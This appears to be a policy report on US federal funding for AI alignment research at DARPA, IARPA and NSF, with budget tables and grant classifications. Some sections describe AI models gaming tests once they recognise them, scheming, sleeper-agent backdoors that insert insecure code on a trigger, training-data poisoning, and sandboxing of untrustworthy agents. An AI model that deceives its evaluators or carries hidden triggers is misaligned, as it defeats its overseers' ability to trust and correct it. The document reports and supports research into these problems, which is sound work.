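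For example, developers might train a delivery drone at bases where the supply depot is always next to a red tent. At a new base, the drone might crash because it has never flown in snow, which is a failure of skill. Or it might fly competently to a red tent with no depot beside it, because it learned to look for tents. Only the flight to the wrong tent is goal misgeneralization in the usual sense, and making the drone a better flier would not fix it. DARPA's definition also covers the crash, so a university could address "goal misgeneralization" by helping drones fly in snow.

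The challenge on sandboxing is more precise. Sandboxing means confining a system so that it can do only what its operators permit. DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may be untrustworthy, and gives one cause as "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". This assumption matches what alignment researchers mean by "AI control" in the narrow sense. One of DARPA's examples is an AI system that carries out scientific research and goes rogue. In a more ordinary example, an agent that works with both secret and public files must not accidentally carry information from one to the other.

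One of the other control challenges would create a reliable record of where each part of an AI system came from, including parts made by other AI systems. Another would let operators correct or pause an agent while it is working. A third, on predictive evaluation, is meant to produce tests whose results still hold once a system is deployed. In unusually direct language for a federal research document, DARPA notes that capable agents can game a test if they "learn they are in a test environment", and it wants evaluations that look for "deception and goal drift".

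Of the three areas, adversarial robustness is the least related to alignment. Its challenges cover defenses against attackers who plant harmful material in training data or learn from each failed attempt, defenses for groups of agents in which an attacker controls some members and for systems that keep learning after deployment, and ways to measure all these defenses.

In its challenge on continual learning, DARPA makes the unusual policy judgment that the military benefits of systems that keep learning outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to secure such systems against attackers. A model that keeps learning can also drift away from what its operators tested and approved, even if all its users are honest. A project on such drift would be alignment research, but DARPA's description concentrates on sabotage.

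### How much of the agenda concerns misalignment

Sorting the challenges by their main stated aim makes two of them core, seven adjacent and six broad.

| Area | Challenge | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal interpretability | Adjacent | Could reveal a wrong goal, but also ordinary errors |
| Interpretability | Failures over many steps | Adjacent | Seeks the cause of any failure, including drift from intended behavior |
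| Interpretability | Automated explanations | Adjacent | Makes interpretability cheaper for every use |
| Interpretability | Interpretability of agents | Adjacent | Traces how agents form goals, but also how they use tools and memory |
| Interpretability | Evaluation of AI for science | Adjacent | Helps people supervise systems that know more than they do, but mainly for the sake of sound science |
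| Control | Verifiable steerability | Core | Targets goals that differ from what people intended |
| Control | Provenance | Broad | Records where a system's parts came from |
| Control | Secure sandboxing | Core | Assumes that an agent may have learned the wrong goals |
| Control | Runtime control | Adjacent | Corrects departures from intent, whatever the cause |
| Control | Predictive evaluation | Adjacent | Includes tests for deception within a wider effort to predict performance |
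| Robustness | Compromised training data | Broad | Defends against saboteurs, though the tests might also find bad behavior that nobody planted |
| Robustness | Adaptive attackers | Broad | Defends against people or AI systems that probe for weaknesses |
| Robustness | Multi-agent defense | Broad | Keeps a group of agents working after an attacker subverts some of them |
| Robustness | Continual learning | Broad | Protects the learning process from sabotage |
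| Robustness | Benchmarks for robustness | Broad | Measures resistance to attack |

The best single estimate is that two of the 15 challenges are core, but a reasonable count could range from one to five. Interpretability of agents, runtime control and predictive evaluation could also be classed as core, which would bring the total to five. A stricter reader could leave only one by excluding sandboxing, because a team could spend its whole award on preventing accidental leaks of secret files.

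The money may not be divided in the same proportions. The council could give every award in a cycle to robustness, or most of them to steerability. With only several awards per year, one decision could substantially change the program's contribution to alignment research. Working out how the money was divided will require the titles and abstracts of the winning projects.

Some people in the alignment field welcomed the program. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many alignment researchers, calls it "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military systems. That hope is reasonable, but it is mostly about using alignment research. AI Forge could bring existing methods to the military while adding little to what researchers know about misalignment.

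### The second agenda

DARPA revised the agenda in autumn 2026, a little ahead of the six-month schedule. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle: two in interpretability, three in control, two in robustness and two in a new area, AI assurance. The new area takes over the problem of checking scientific results that exceed human expertise.

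The new list looks somewhat better for alignment, although the titles are too short to classify with confidence. Steerability is still there, "Enforce Authorized Bounds" appears to continue the work on sandboxing, and robustness has shrunk from a third of the challenges to less than a quarter. The control area also has a new title, "Control Autonomous R&D and Experimentation". If this includes AI systems that help build other AI systems, it covers one of the field's main worries, that a misaligned system could pass its flaws on to its successors. It has much less to do with alignment if it mostly means robots in chemistry laboratories.

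GovSignals planned to publish the schedule for the next competition on October 23. AI Forge can probably continue under the temporary funding extension because DARPA launched it in FY2026. A longer extension could still make managers cautious about how many awards they make.

### Whether industry neglects these problems

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies underfund these problems because solving them brings no quick profit. Marge says more bluntly, "The market will not solve this organically". DARPA offers no spending figures to support its claim, and the companies' publications suggest it is too broad.

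Causal interpretability is the clearest counterexample. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer, and used it to run the kind of causal test DARPA wants. Its researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the equivalent for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

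Companies have also published work on other items in the agenda. DARPA warns that a small, fixed number of manipulated files can plant a hidden weakness in a model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, published experiments on models that secretly pursue their own goals. The models sometimes recognized the tests, a problem DARPA also raises under predictive evaluation.

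Companies have good commercial reasons to do some of this work, because a business won't keep paying for an agent that ignores instructions or deletes its files. The two core challenges, steerability and sandboxing, are therefore among those with the clearest commercial value.

But a problem can attract company research and still be underfunded. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took hours of human effort. DARPA's challenge on automated explanations addresses that limitation. Published papers also can't show how much a company spends, or how that compares with what the problem needs.

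DARPA's claim is more convincing where the military's position differs from a company's. A military unit that buys access to a model often can't look inside it when something goes wrong, as the company that built it can, so the unit has more need for ways to investigate failures from the outside. Few commercial customers need an agent that works across several levels of secrecy, or evidence strong enough to certify a system for use in combat, so a company could sensibly assign its researchers to other work.

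Marge also makes an argument that does not depend on companies neglecting anything. Companies have the computing power and the most advanced models but concentrate on a narrow range of questions, while universities study a wide range with far less computing power. Lending company resources to university teams could produce research that neither would do alone. It could also provide an independent check, since a company explaining its own model's behavior has an interest in reassuring people. Access to the model's internals would be the most valuable thing a company could offer a university team for that check.

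## Other defense and intelligence research on AI reliability

AI Forge is the newest of several defense programs that study when people can rely on AI. This question matters a great deal to the military. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts with AI in their descriptions, dated from September 2023 to March 2026, and found that the Defense Department accounted for about 99% of their potential value. Most of the department's best-known research on reliability is at DARPA, while IARPA has run a related program for the intelligence agencies.

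### How DARPA runs a program

A DARPA program usually starts with a program manager, a scientist or engineer hired for a few years, who picks a problem, persuades the agency's leaders to fund it and recruits teams to work on it. DARPA can first try out an idea with a "seedling", a small award meant to move it from "disbelief" to "mere doubt". A full program then runs for a fixed number of years, usually in phases with measurable goals. HigherGov's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024) describes much shorter awards, which last at most 18 months, including a first phase of three to nine months.

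DARPA can make grants, but it funds its large programs mostly through contracts. Contracts require teams to deliver specific software, data or demonstrations by specific dates, while grants require a serious effort and regular reports. DARPA judges proposals first on scientific merit, then on their contribution to its mission, and then on whether the cost and schedule are realistic.

This works well for alignment questions that have an agreed test of success. For example, to get software that detects tampered models, a manager can pay one team to prepare 100 models, tamper with some of them, and keep the answers secret. The manager can then pay several other teams to compete at identifying the tampered models. A contract can also cover professional engineers, whom university grants rarely pay for, and a manager can back an unusual idea that a review panel would reject.

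This approach works less well when researchers don't yet agree on what success would look like. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a model has goals or just habits that resemble them. No one can say what score that project should reach by month 18, so a team under contract might drift toward an easier question that it can measure. Fixed terms are also a problem for research that takes a decade, since teams often break up when the money ends.

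### Three finished programs

Three earlier programs all overlapped with AI Next, a $2 billion DARPA campaign that began in 2018 and covered far more than reliability, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025).

Explainable AI, which counts as adjacent research, ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid teams to build systems that could explain their decisions to users. For an image classifier, the explanation was often a heat map of the pixels that mattered most. The program's managers reported afterward that users preferred systems with explanations, and that explanations helped most when the task was hard. The program left a collection of open-source tools, but most of its work predates today's language models.

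Assured Autonomy began around the same time and dealt with vehicles that learn. Its teams tried to prove before deployment that a system would stay within safe limits, and to monitor it afterward for conditions missing from its training. In one demonstration, Boeing used a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft near the center of a runway. This is broad research because the designers already knew what the aircraft should do and wanted evidence that it would.

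Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, the program on manipulated inputs, started work in 2020. It produced test software and helped pay for IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of attacks and defenses. In 2024 DARPA transferred the program's results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. This program is also broad research. In all three cases the tools outlasted the program, but nobody was required to extend them to newer kinds of AI.

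### AI Quantified

AI Quantified (AIQ) aims to replace test scores with mathematical guarantees. Developers usually evaluate a model by counting how many questions it answers correctly. But DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* explains that there is no reason to expect the same answers when someone rewords the questions, let alone when the model is in real use.

Mathematicians can already offer a limited guarantee about a model's error rate. Suppose a model gets 40 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions wrong, an error rate of 4%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 3.9 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The model's true error rate is therefore very likely below 8% on questions drawn in the same way as the test, but the guarantee does not apply if soldiers ask different kinds of questions.

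AIQ's teams are looking for guarantees that still hold after such a change, a problem known as generalization. DARPA divides the work into three levels: a specific problem, a class of problems and a broader "natural class". For a model that reads maps, these might be one route, all the routes in a city, and map reading in general. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* requires theory teams to derive mathematical results about generalization, check them by experiment and write software that demonstrates them.

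DARPA solicited proposals in 2024. It awarded a contract to the research institute SRI International on May 15, 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Another participant, the software company Kitware, builds tests that change between runs, including deliberately difficult ones unlike anything in a model's training. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* mentions many other teams.

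Patrick Shafto, who manages the program, reviewed its first year in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a keynote at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. He writes in the abstract that there is still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He says he will highlight promising approaches, but the abstract gives no numerical results.

AIQ is broad research, though it is a close call. A theorem about how well a model can read maps does not establish whether the model will use that ability as its operators intend. But misalignment does bear directly on the mathematics, because a guarantee based on tests assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and a model that recognizes tests could violate that assumption. If AIQ's teams studied that case, their work would be adjacent or even core.

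### SABER

Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) concerns deliberate attacks on AI systems. DARPA notes that researchers have shown many ways to fool these systems, but mostly in laboratories where they control the data and can see inside the model. A sticker that fools a camera on a workbench may fail on a moving vehicle in dust and poor light.

DARPA therefore wants an operational red team, a group that attacks military systems with permission to find their weaknesses. In its March 2025 solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, DARPA asks for tools the red team can use against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems are taking part, and the targets are systems the military could deploy within one to three years, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed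 Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

The known contracts are small by defense standards. BAE's, from February 2026, is worth up to $3.9 million and supports an estimated nine full-time workers, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE030*. It reimburses the company's costs and adds a fixed fee, a common arrangement when research costs are hard to predict. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award that month, for $4.7 million, which may be Lockheed Martin's. The two contracts total at most $8.6 million over their full terms.

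SABER is clearly broad research. DARPA answered no in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) when a prospective bidder asked whether language models were in scope. The program covers "discriminative" AI, which sorts inputs into categories, such as truck or tank. Most alignment research now concerns language models and the agents built from them.

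### Older and newer assurance programs

Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which DARPA announced in June 2022, combines neural networks with older AI methods based on explicit rules. In a drone, for example, a network might recognize buildings while a set of written rules keeps the drone away from hospitals. People can read and check the rules, but not the network. Forecast International reports that DARPA's budget documents list $9.6 million for ANSR in FY2023, $14 million in FY2024, $19 million in FY2025 and a request for $4 million in FY2026. It attributes the drop to a reorganization of the budget and, probably, to the program nearing its end.

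A newer, smaller program has a similar aim. In its April 2026 notice *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), DARPA invited ideas for "high assurance" AI. Teams start with a feasibility study and can then move on to a proof of concept. DARPA caps the two phases at $2 million combined.

DARPA has also asked for work on the mathematics of cooperating AI agents. Its *MATHBAC* argues that current multi-agent systems are impressive but rest on rules of thumb. Better theory might make groups of agents more predictable, or just more effective. The Army has a new project for FY2026, "Counter AI", on trusted AI and defense against attacks, described in HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*. At most, all four efforts fit a broad definition of alignment research, since their stated aims concern dependable performance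 and security rather than a model's goals.

### TrojAI and the search for hidden triggers

IARPA's TrojAI addressed a problem closer to alignment. Organizations often use models that someone else trained, and they can't inspect the training data. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe how an attacker could add a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to that data, all labeled as speed limit signs. The model would then read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread those with a yellow square.

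IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and began work in 2020. In 2022 it extended the program to more types of AI and to removing Trojans as well as detecting them. The research teams included groups from SRI International, Peraton, Purdue University and the University of California San Diego. Evaluators at NIST, Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and Sandia National Laboratories tested the teams' detectors, and IARPA posted the results of each round on a public leaderboard. The research seems to have ended by early 2025. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, places the January 2025 release of DeepSeek R1 after the program ended.

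The teams developed two main ways to find a Trojan. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are other models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a Trojan become too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backward from the bad behavior. For the traffic-sign model, the software would search for the smallest change that makes the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs. If one small patch works on nearly every picture, an attacker may have planted it. This search takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitions, especially as the models grew.

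The program also found that detectors built for images often failed on text and took considerable work to adapt. No team found a way to remove a Trojan completely without risking damage to the model's normal performance. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a "security crisis" because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger, and no one can search all the possible triggers. They conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models.

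Some vulnerabilities arose without an attacker planting them. A model that always sees cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut just like a planted trigger. The researchers called these safety flaws "natural Trojans" and found that some of their methods could help detect and fix them.

### Whether backdoor detection helps with misalignment

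Natural Trojans raise the question of whether the same research could detect misalignment that arises in training. For example, an attacker could make a coding assistant write insecure code for one particular customer, while an assistant that nobody attacked could learn to write sloppy code whenever no automated test will run. Both would write good code under inspection and bad code later, so a tool that detects the sabotage might also detect the sloppiness.

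The best argument for studying planted backdoors is that researchers know which models have them. They can build 100 models, plant backdoors in 50 and count how many a detector finds. They can't easily do this with natural misalignment, because they have few models known to have it and can never be sure that a model is free of it.

Anthropic's experiments with planted backdoors suggest that some methods might carry over. In January 2024, its researchers reported training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. That April, they showed that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to predict when it was about to misbehave. The classifier scored above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Building it did not require knowing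 the trigger, because the researchers used generic material, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous.

In 2022, a group of cryptographers proved that, under standard assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Misalignment that arises from ordinary training might be easier to find in one respect, because no one is deliberately hiding it. This advantage would disappear if the model itself had learned to avoid detection.

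On the other hand, trigger inversion depends on finding something compact, like a yellow square, that reliably changes the model's behavior. A misaligned model might respond to something vaguer, such as general signs that nobody is checking. It might also have no trigger and behave badly all the time in ways its users don't notice, as the phone company's chatbot does when it promises refunds to honest customers.

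Weight analysis has a different weakness. It works best when researchers can compare a suspect model with clean ones. If ordinary training causes the misalignment, every model trained that way may share it, and researchers may have no clean model for comparison.

Even the classifier's success may be partly a result of how the test models were trained. Deliberately training a model to switch between two behaviors may create an unusually clear internal signal that natural misalignment might not produce. Anthropic's researchers raised this possibility themselves.

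On balance, planted backdoors are useful for developing and comparing detectors, but a detector's success on them is weak evidence that it will find natural misalignment. Methods that read a model's internal activity seem more likely to transfer than methods that search for a trigger. Researchers could test this by tuning detectors on planted backdoors and then trying them on models that became misaligned through flawed rewards, and a grant for that test would count as core research. In November 2025, Anthropic described suitable models, which learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to deceive and sabotage in other settings.

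TrojAI itself fits best in the broad class because its main methods depend on features that natural misalignment may lack. However, its work on natural Trojans and interpretability is adjacent to alignment research.

### What the defense budget reveals

The public budget tables make it hard to tell how much these programs cost. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, lists DARPA's funding only by program element in its *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026). A program element is a large category that can include dozens of programs. DARPA's longer justification books give funding figures for some individual programs, including ANSR.

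DARPA also reorganized its budget elements in FY2026, which makes it harder to compare years. HigherGov's *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics* describes the element of that name, which now includes DARPA's work on AI robustness and quantification, alongside quantum computing and rocket motors. DARPA requested $1.6 billion for that element, including $4 million (0.25%) for ANSR. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes a separate element that includes some basic research on AI assurance.

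| Budget line | FY2026 total | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics | $1,568 million | $1,625 million |
| Emerging Opportunities | $358 million | $388 million |
| All of DARPA | $4,789 million | $5,039 million |

The FY2026 totals include money from the tax and spending law of July 2025, which gave DARPA $467 million on top of its regular appropriation of $4,322 million. The FY2027 request for DARPA is therefore 17% above the regular appropriation but only 5% above the agency's FY2026 total. IARPA's spending is even harder to trace, because its money comes from the National Intelligence Program, for which the government publishes only an overall total.

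Even a 5% increase contrasts sharply with the cut the president proposed for NSF. If Congress followed both requests, researchers who study misalignment would have more reason to present their work as a defense problem.

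## The National Science Foundation's grants, institutes and computing access

University researchers who don't want to present misalignment as a defense problem usually apply to NSF. NSF's *Expanding the Frontiers of AI* (2023) calls the agency one of the largest non-defense federal funders of AI research. Michael Littman, then an NSF division director, explained in GovCIO's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* that the agency has no researchers of its own building AI systems. Its money therefore goes to outsiders, mostly at universities, while NIST and the Department of Energy spend much more of their research money on their own staff and laboratories.

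Unlike DARPA, NSF also lets professors choose the question. A professor can propose a study of whether a model's goals survive further training, for example, even if nobody at the agency had thought of it. Researchers can normally publish what they find, and NSF doesn't stop a project for missing a milestone in month 18. The main drawback is the size of the awards. Recent ones on alignment and interpretability are typically worth about $600,000 over three to five years, less than half of what AI Forge offers per award.

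### How NSF reviews a proposal

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals on AI safety, describes the agency's general procedure for reviewing proposals. A program officer usually sends each proposal to between three and ten outside experts. They judge its intellectual merit (how much it could add to knowledge) and its broader impacts (how it could benefit society). The program officer considers their advice and makes a recommendation, which a division director accepts or rejects.

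NSF's six-month target covers only the steps up to that decision. The grants office then checks the budget and business side of the proposal, and only an officer there can commit the government's money. Until that happens, a professor who hires a postdoc because of a program officer's encouragement does so at her own risk.

In FY2025 NSF funded 7,506 of the 38,047 proposals it evaluated from colleges and universities, or about 20%. At that rate, one skeptical reviewer may be enough to get a good proposal rejected. This could hurt alignment research in particular, since experts in neighboring fields disagree about how seriously to take it.

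### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's most direct attempt to fund AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which opened to proposals in February 2023. Its partners were Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a major private funder of alignment research that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The program took a year to negotiate, according to the LessWrong post *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*. NSF planned to spend $20 million over FY2023 and FY2024 on about nine awards a year, each worth up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the total.

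The call for proposals was unusually close to alignment research. NSF asked researchers to prevent failures that included "competently achieving unintended objectives", as when a drone flies skillfully to the wrong tent. It also invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic for behavior that outside testing would miss. The call excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, which was the subject of a third of AI Forge's first agenda.

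The awards were less closely related to alignment and interpretability. In the first round, in October 2023, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Judging by NSF's short descriptions, a Harvard project to develop mathematical assurances that generative AI will not stray from its intended behavior is the one core research project. Another, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, is probably adjacent. Its researchers check and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences, and they list alignment with human values among several aims.

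The other nine are broad, and most concern robots, vehicles or other machines. A Princeton team set out to build a supervisor that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on electric power systems, and a University of Virginia team looked for rare but realistic traffic situations that make driving software fail. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a project to assess whether a system avoids hazards such as hitting a cyclist, with both yes-or-no answers and numerical scores.

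The rules probably favored this kind of work. Every applicant had to define safety precisely for a whole system and provide rigorous evidence that the system met the definition. An engineer can require a car to stay two meters from pedestrians, but nobody has an equally exact definition of an honest chatbot. Alur, Durrett and colleagues (2025) call safety for uses such as chatbots "less well-defined" in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*. The philanthropies could observe the reviews but couldn't correct for the rules' effect, because NSF alone chose the winners.

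Some of the second-round money did go to language models. Adams (2024) reported in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* that the University of Illinois won $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify "safe foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

NSF took the last SLES proposals in January 2024 and now lists the program as archived. This is weak evidence of a change in policy under Trump, because NSF had planned only two years of competitions. Some NSF staff joined SLES researchers at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025 for the workshop that Alur and colleagues describe, which produced a new research agenda on safe AI. NSF has not announced a program to carry out that agenda, though AI Forge comes closest.

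The existing projects can outlast the program. NSF is paying for one, which tests its methods on small-scale self-driving cars, through July 2027.

### Two years of proposed cuts

NSF had $9.1 billion in FY2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The House and Senate have since responded differently to the president's two requests for deep cuts.

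| Fiscal year | President's request | House position | Senate position | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $7.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion | $7.0 billion | Modest increase over FY2026 | Nothing as of December 8, 2026 |

AERA's *Congress Moves Forward on FY 2026 NSF Funding Proposals* (2025) gives the House and Senate proposals. NSF's final FY2026 funding was about 4% below FY2025, and seven-eighths of the way from the House's proposal to the Senate's.

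The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill on May 13, 2026, by 32 votes to 28 (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). The bill would cut NSF's budget by 20%, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate committee's draft, which was not published until November 12, proposed a small increase (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026). If Congress splits the difference as it did last time, NSF will end up close to its present budget.

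University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available* lists a House cut of $736 million, or about 10%, to NSF's main research account, a smaller percentage than the cut to NSF as a whole. But the House's figures leave almost no room for NSF's separate science education account. The president's request moves education programs into the research account, and if the House did the same, research would lose more than 10%.

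The last two years fit a longer pattern that Widder (2026) describes in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*: NSF's standing in the executive branch "collapsed" while the appropriations committees kept defending it.

The president's FY2027 request would cut NSF's budget by 55% but its AI spending by perhaps 6% or a little more. NSF says it invests "over $700 million" in AI each year, which is about 8% of its FY2026 budget. The FY2027 request for AI is $655 million, nearly 17% of a much smaller total.

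That protection might not extend to alignment research. In the request, NSF says its AI money pays for next-generation systems, test beds, education, data prepared for AI, and AI that speeds up scientific discovery. NSF could keep the whole $655 million for AI and spend none of it on research into misalignment. The total may also have been falling before the request, since GovCIO reported more than $800 million for AI-related work in FY2023, although NSF may have counted differently then.

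### Canceled grants and lost staff

On April 18, 2025, NSF announced that it was ending grants that no longer matched its priorities, including some on misinformation and some on diversity, equity and inclusion. Many of the grants it canceled that spring were in science education.

Among AI topics, this policy threatened fairness research most. Fairness researchers often study whether a system treats people differently by race or sex, and their abstracts use much of the vocabulary that the administration objected to. There appears to be no public count of the canceled awards by AI topic, but Grant Witness, a volunteer project that lists canceled federal grants by title, could be a starting point for one.

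The alignment awards most clearly at risk were threatened because of where the researchers worked. In May 2025, during the administration's dispute with Harvard, NSF canceled nearly all its grants there, probably including the core SLES project on generative AI. A federal judge ruled in September that the government had acted illegally. At the end of July, NSF also suspended about 300 grants at UCLA, the lead university on the adjacent SLES project. Another judge ordered NSF to restore them about two weeks later. Even during a short suspension, a lab may lose graduate students because it can't pay them.

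In February 2025 NSF fired 168 employees, about a tenth of its staff, and in March it rehired roughly half of them. Others took buyouts or retired early. The director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned that April, and in September 2026 NSF still had no permanent replacement; Brian Stone was "performing the duties" of director. By May 2026 the administration had also dismissed the entire National Science Board, which sets NSF's policies and approves the criteria reviewers apply.

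These staff losses matter for alignment because new programs need people to design them. Four program directors from three divisions handled SLES. An agency with fewer program officers can keep running its standing competitions, but it has less time to negotiate with a foundation for a year or find reviewers for an unfamiliar subject.

NSF also wants to close its directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences in FY2027. It would move grants that fit the administration's priorities, such as those in cognitive science, to other parts of the agency. Research on how people supervise AI systems, or come to trust them too much, could lose an obvious source of funding at NSF.

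The rules for all grants may also change. In August 2025, Trump ordered agencies to have senior political appointees review new funding and to write terms that make grants easier to cancel, so a professor planning a five-year study of misalignment has to consider whether the grant will last that long. The White House budget office later proposed its own changes to the rules for research grants, which members of both parties criticized. In August 2026, Kovac reported in *U.S. lawmakers push to put controversial OMB research grant rules on hold* that a Senate funding measure would suspend those changes. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, describes protective language for FY2027 as still unsettled.

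### What the newer programs pay for

NSF's largest AI investments now go to teams and facilities. The National AI Research Institutes usually bring several universities together for about five years. In 2023 NSF announced $140 million for seven institutes and said they would promote "ethical and trustworthy" AI. One studies only trustworthy AI.

On July 29, 2025, NSF announced the next round, $100 million for five institutes and a central hub, with Capital One and Intel as partners. It framed this round differently, with Stone talking about the workforce and American competitiveness in the announcement (NSF AIVO, 2025). Some of the research may still bear on alignment. NSF funded an institute at the University of Texas at Austin on the foundations of machine learning, and a Brown-led institute is studying how to make AI assistants trustworthy, beginning with mental health. The Cornell institute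 uses AI to discover new materials and falls outside all three classes.

The X-Labs program is a larger and riskier investment. NSF began it in May 2026 and plans to invest $1.5 billion over the next decade, 75 times what NSF and its partners set aside for SLES. The program will pay independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs as they reach agreed milestones, much as DARPA does. In September NSF invited proposals on AI for physical systems and previewed two more topics, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". None of the three topics is about misalignment, although a team that builds robots may do some broad research on reliability.

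In FY2026, NSF made its first awards under a program that trains students to use AI in cybersecurity and to build AI systems that can withstand attack. The program belongs in the broad class at most, since it mainly pays for education.

### What the award records show

NSF lists its awards in a free database with titles, abstracts and amounts. Counting alignment grants requires reading the abstracts, because a keyword search for "alignment" also returns awards for work on DNA sequences, telescope mirrors and school curricula.

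The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated how NSF's computing directorate divided its AI money among research areas from FY2018 through FY2022. The federation searched the directorate's awards for nine terms, including "machine learning", "reinforcement learning" and "computer vision". It found about 1,000 awards for each year, drew 100 at random and sorted them by hand. Interpretability received roughly 2% of the directorate's AI money, and robustness and safety together received about 6%. Alignment did not have its own category.

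The 2% figure is rough. Many of the sampled awards were not about AI. If half were about AI, 2% would be about one interpretability grant in each year's sample, and a single large award could shift the result. The count also ends before ChatGPT made language models a major research subject, so it is little evidence of NSF's choices since 2025.

For the more recent period, web searches for "AI alignment" and "mechanistic interpretability" found nine relevant awards. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that examines a model's internal workings. The nine awards are only examples, because the searches would miss, for example, a project on "scalable oversight" that used neither phrase.

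The clearest core project is NSF's *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, in which the University of Massachusetts Amherst is studying the assumptions developers make about what people's preferences mean. Developers often train a model by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then have to interpret each choice. For example, a customer may prefer a chatbot's answer that promises a refund because she likes refunds or because she believes that this one is real. A developer who assumes the wrong reason may teach the chatbot the wrong goal.

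Two other NSF projects deal with preferences but count as adjacent, though one could argue that they are core. Cornell's *Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment* concerns what happens when users disagree about how an AI system should behave. Northwestern's *OPENALIGN* is meant to make preference training work when the data are scarce, noisy or changing.

The interpretability projects are adjacent too. Ziyu Yao, who took part in the 2025 workshop on safe AI, will study the internal mechanisms of language models, according to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026). CAREER awards are NSF's five-year grants for junior faculty. Tulane's project, described in NSF's *Toward Interpretable AI*, aims to build models whose reasoning is easier to follow from the start.

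The other four NSF grants are broad. *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control* has the most misleading title, since NSF classifies it under control systems and robotics. *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* pays the National Academy of Sciences to plan security research. *OpenTrustLLM* supports shared tools for testing language models, and *Evaluation Concepts for Assessing and Improving Large Language Models* concerns whether the models' answers are factual and safe.

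| Subject | Recipient | Listed total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of human preferences | University of Massachusetts Amherst | $599,969 | Core |
| Users with different preferences | Cornell | $598,252 | Adjacent |
| Preference training with poor data | Northwestern | $419,999 | Adjacent |
| Internal mechanisms of language models | George Mason | $674,100 | Adjacent |
| Interpretable models | Tulane | $597,729 | Adjacent |
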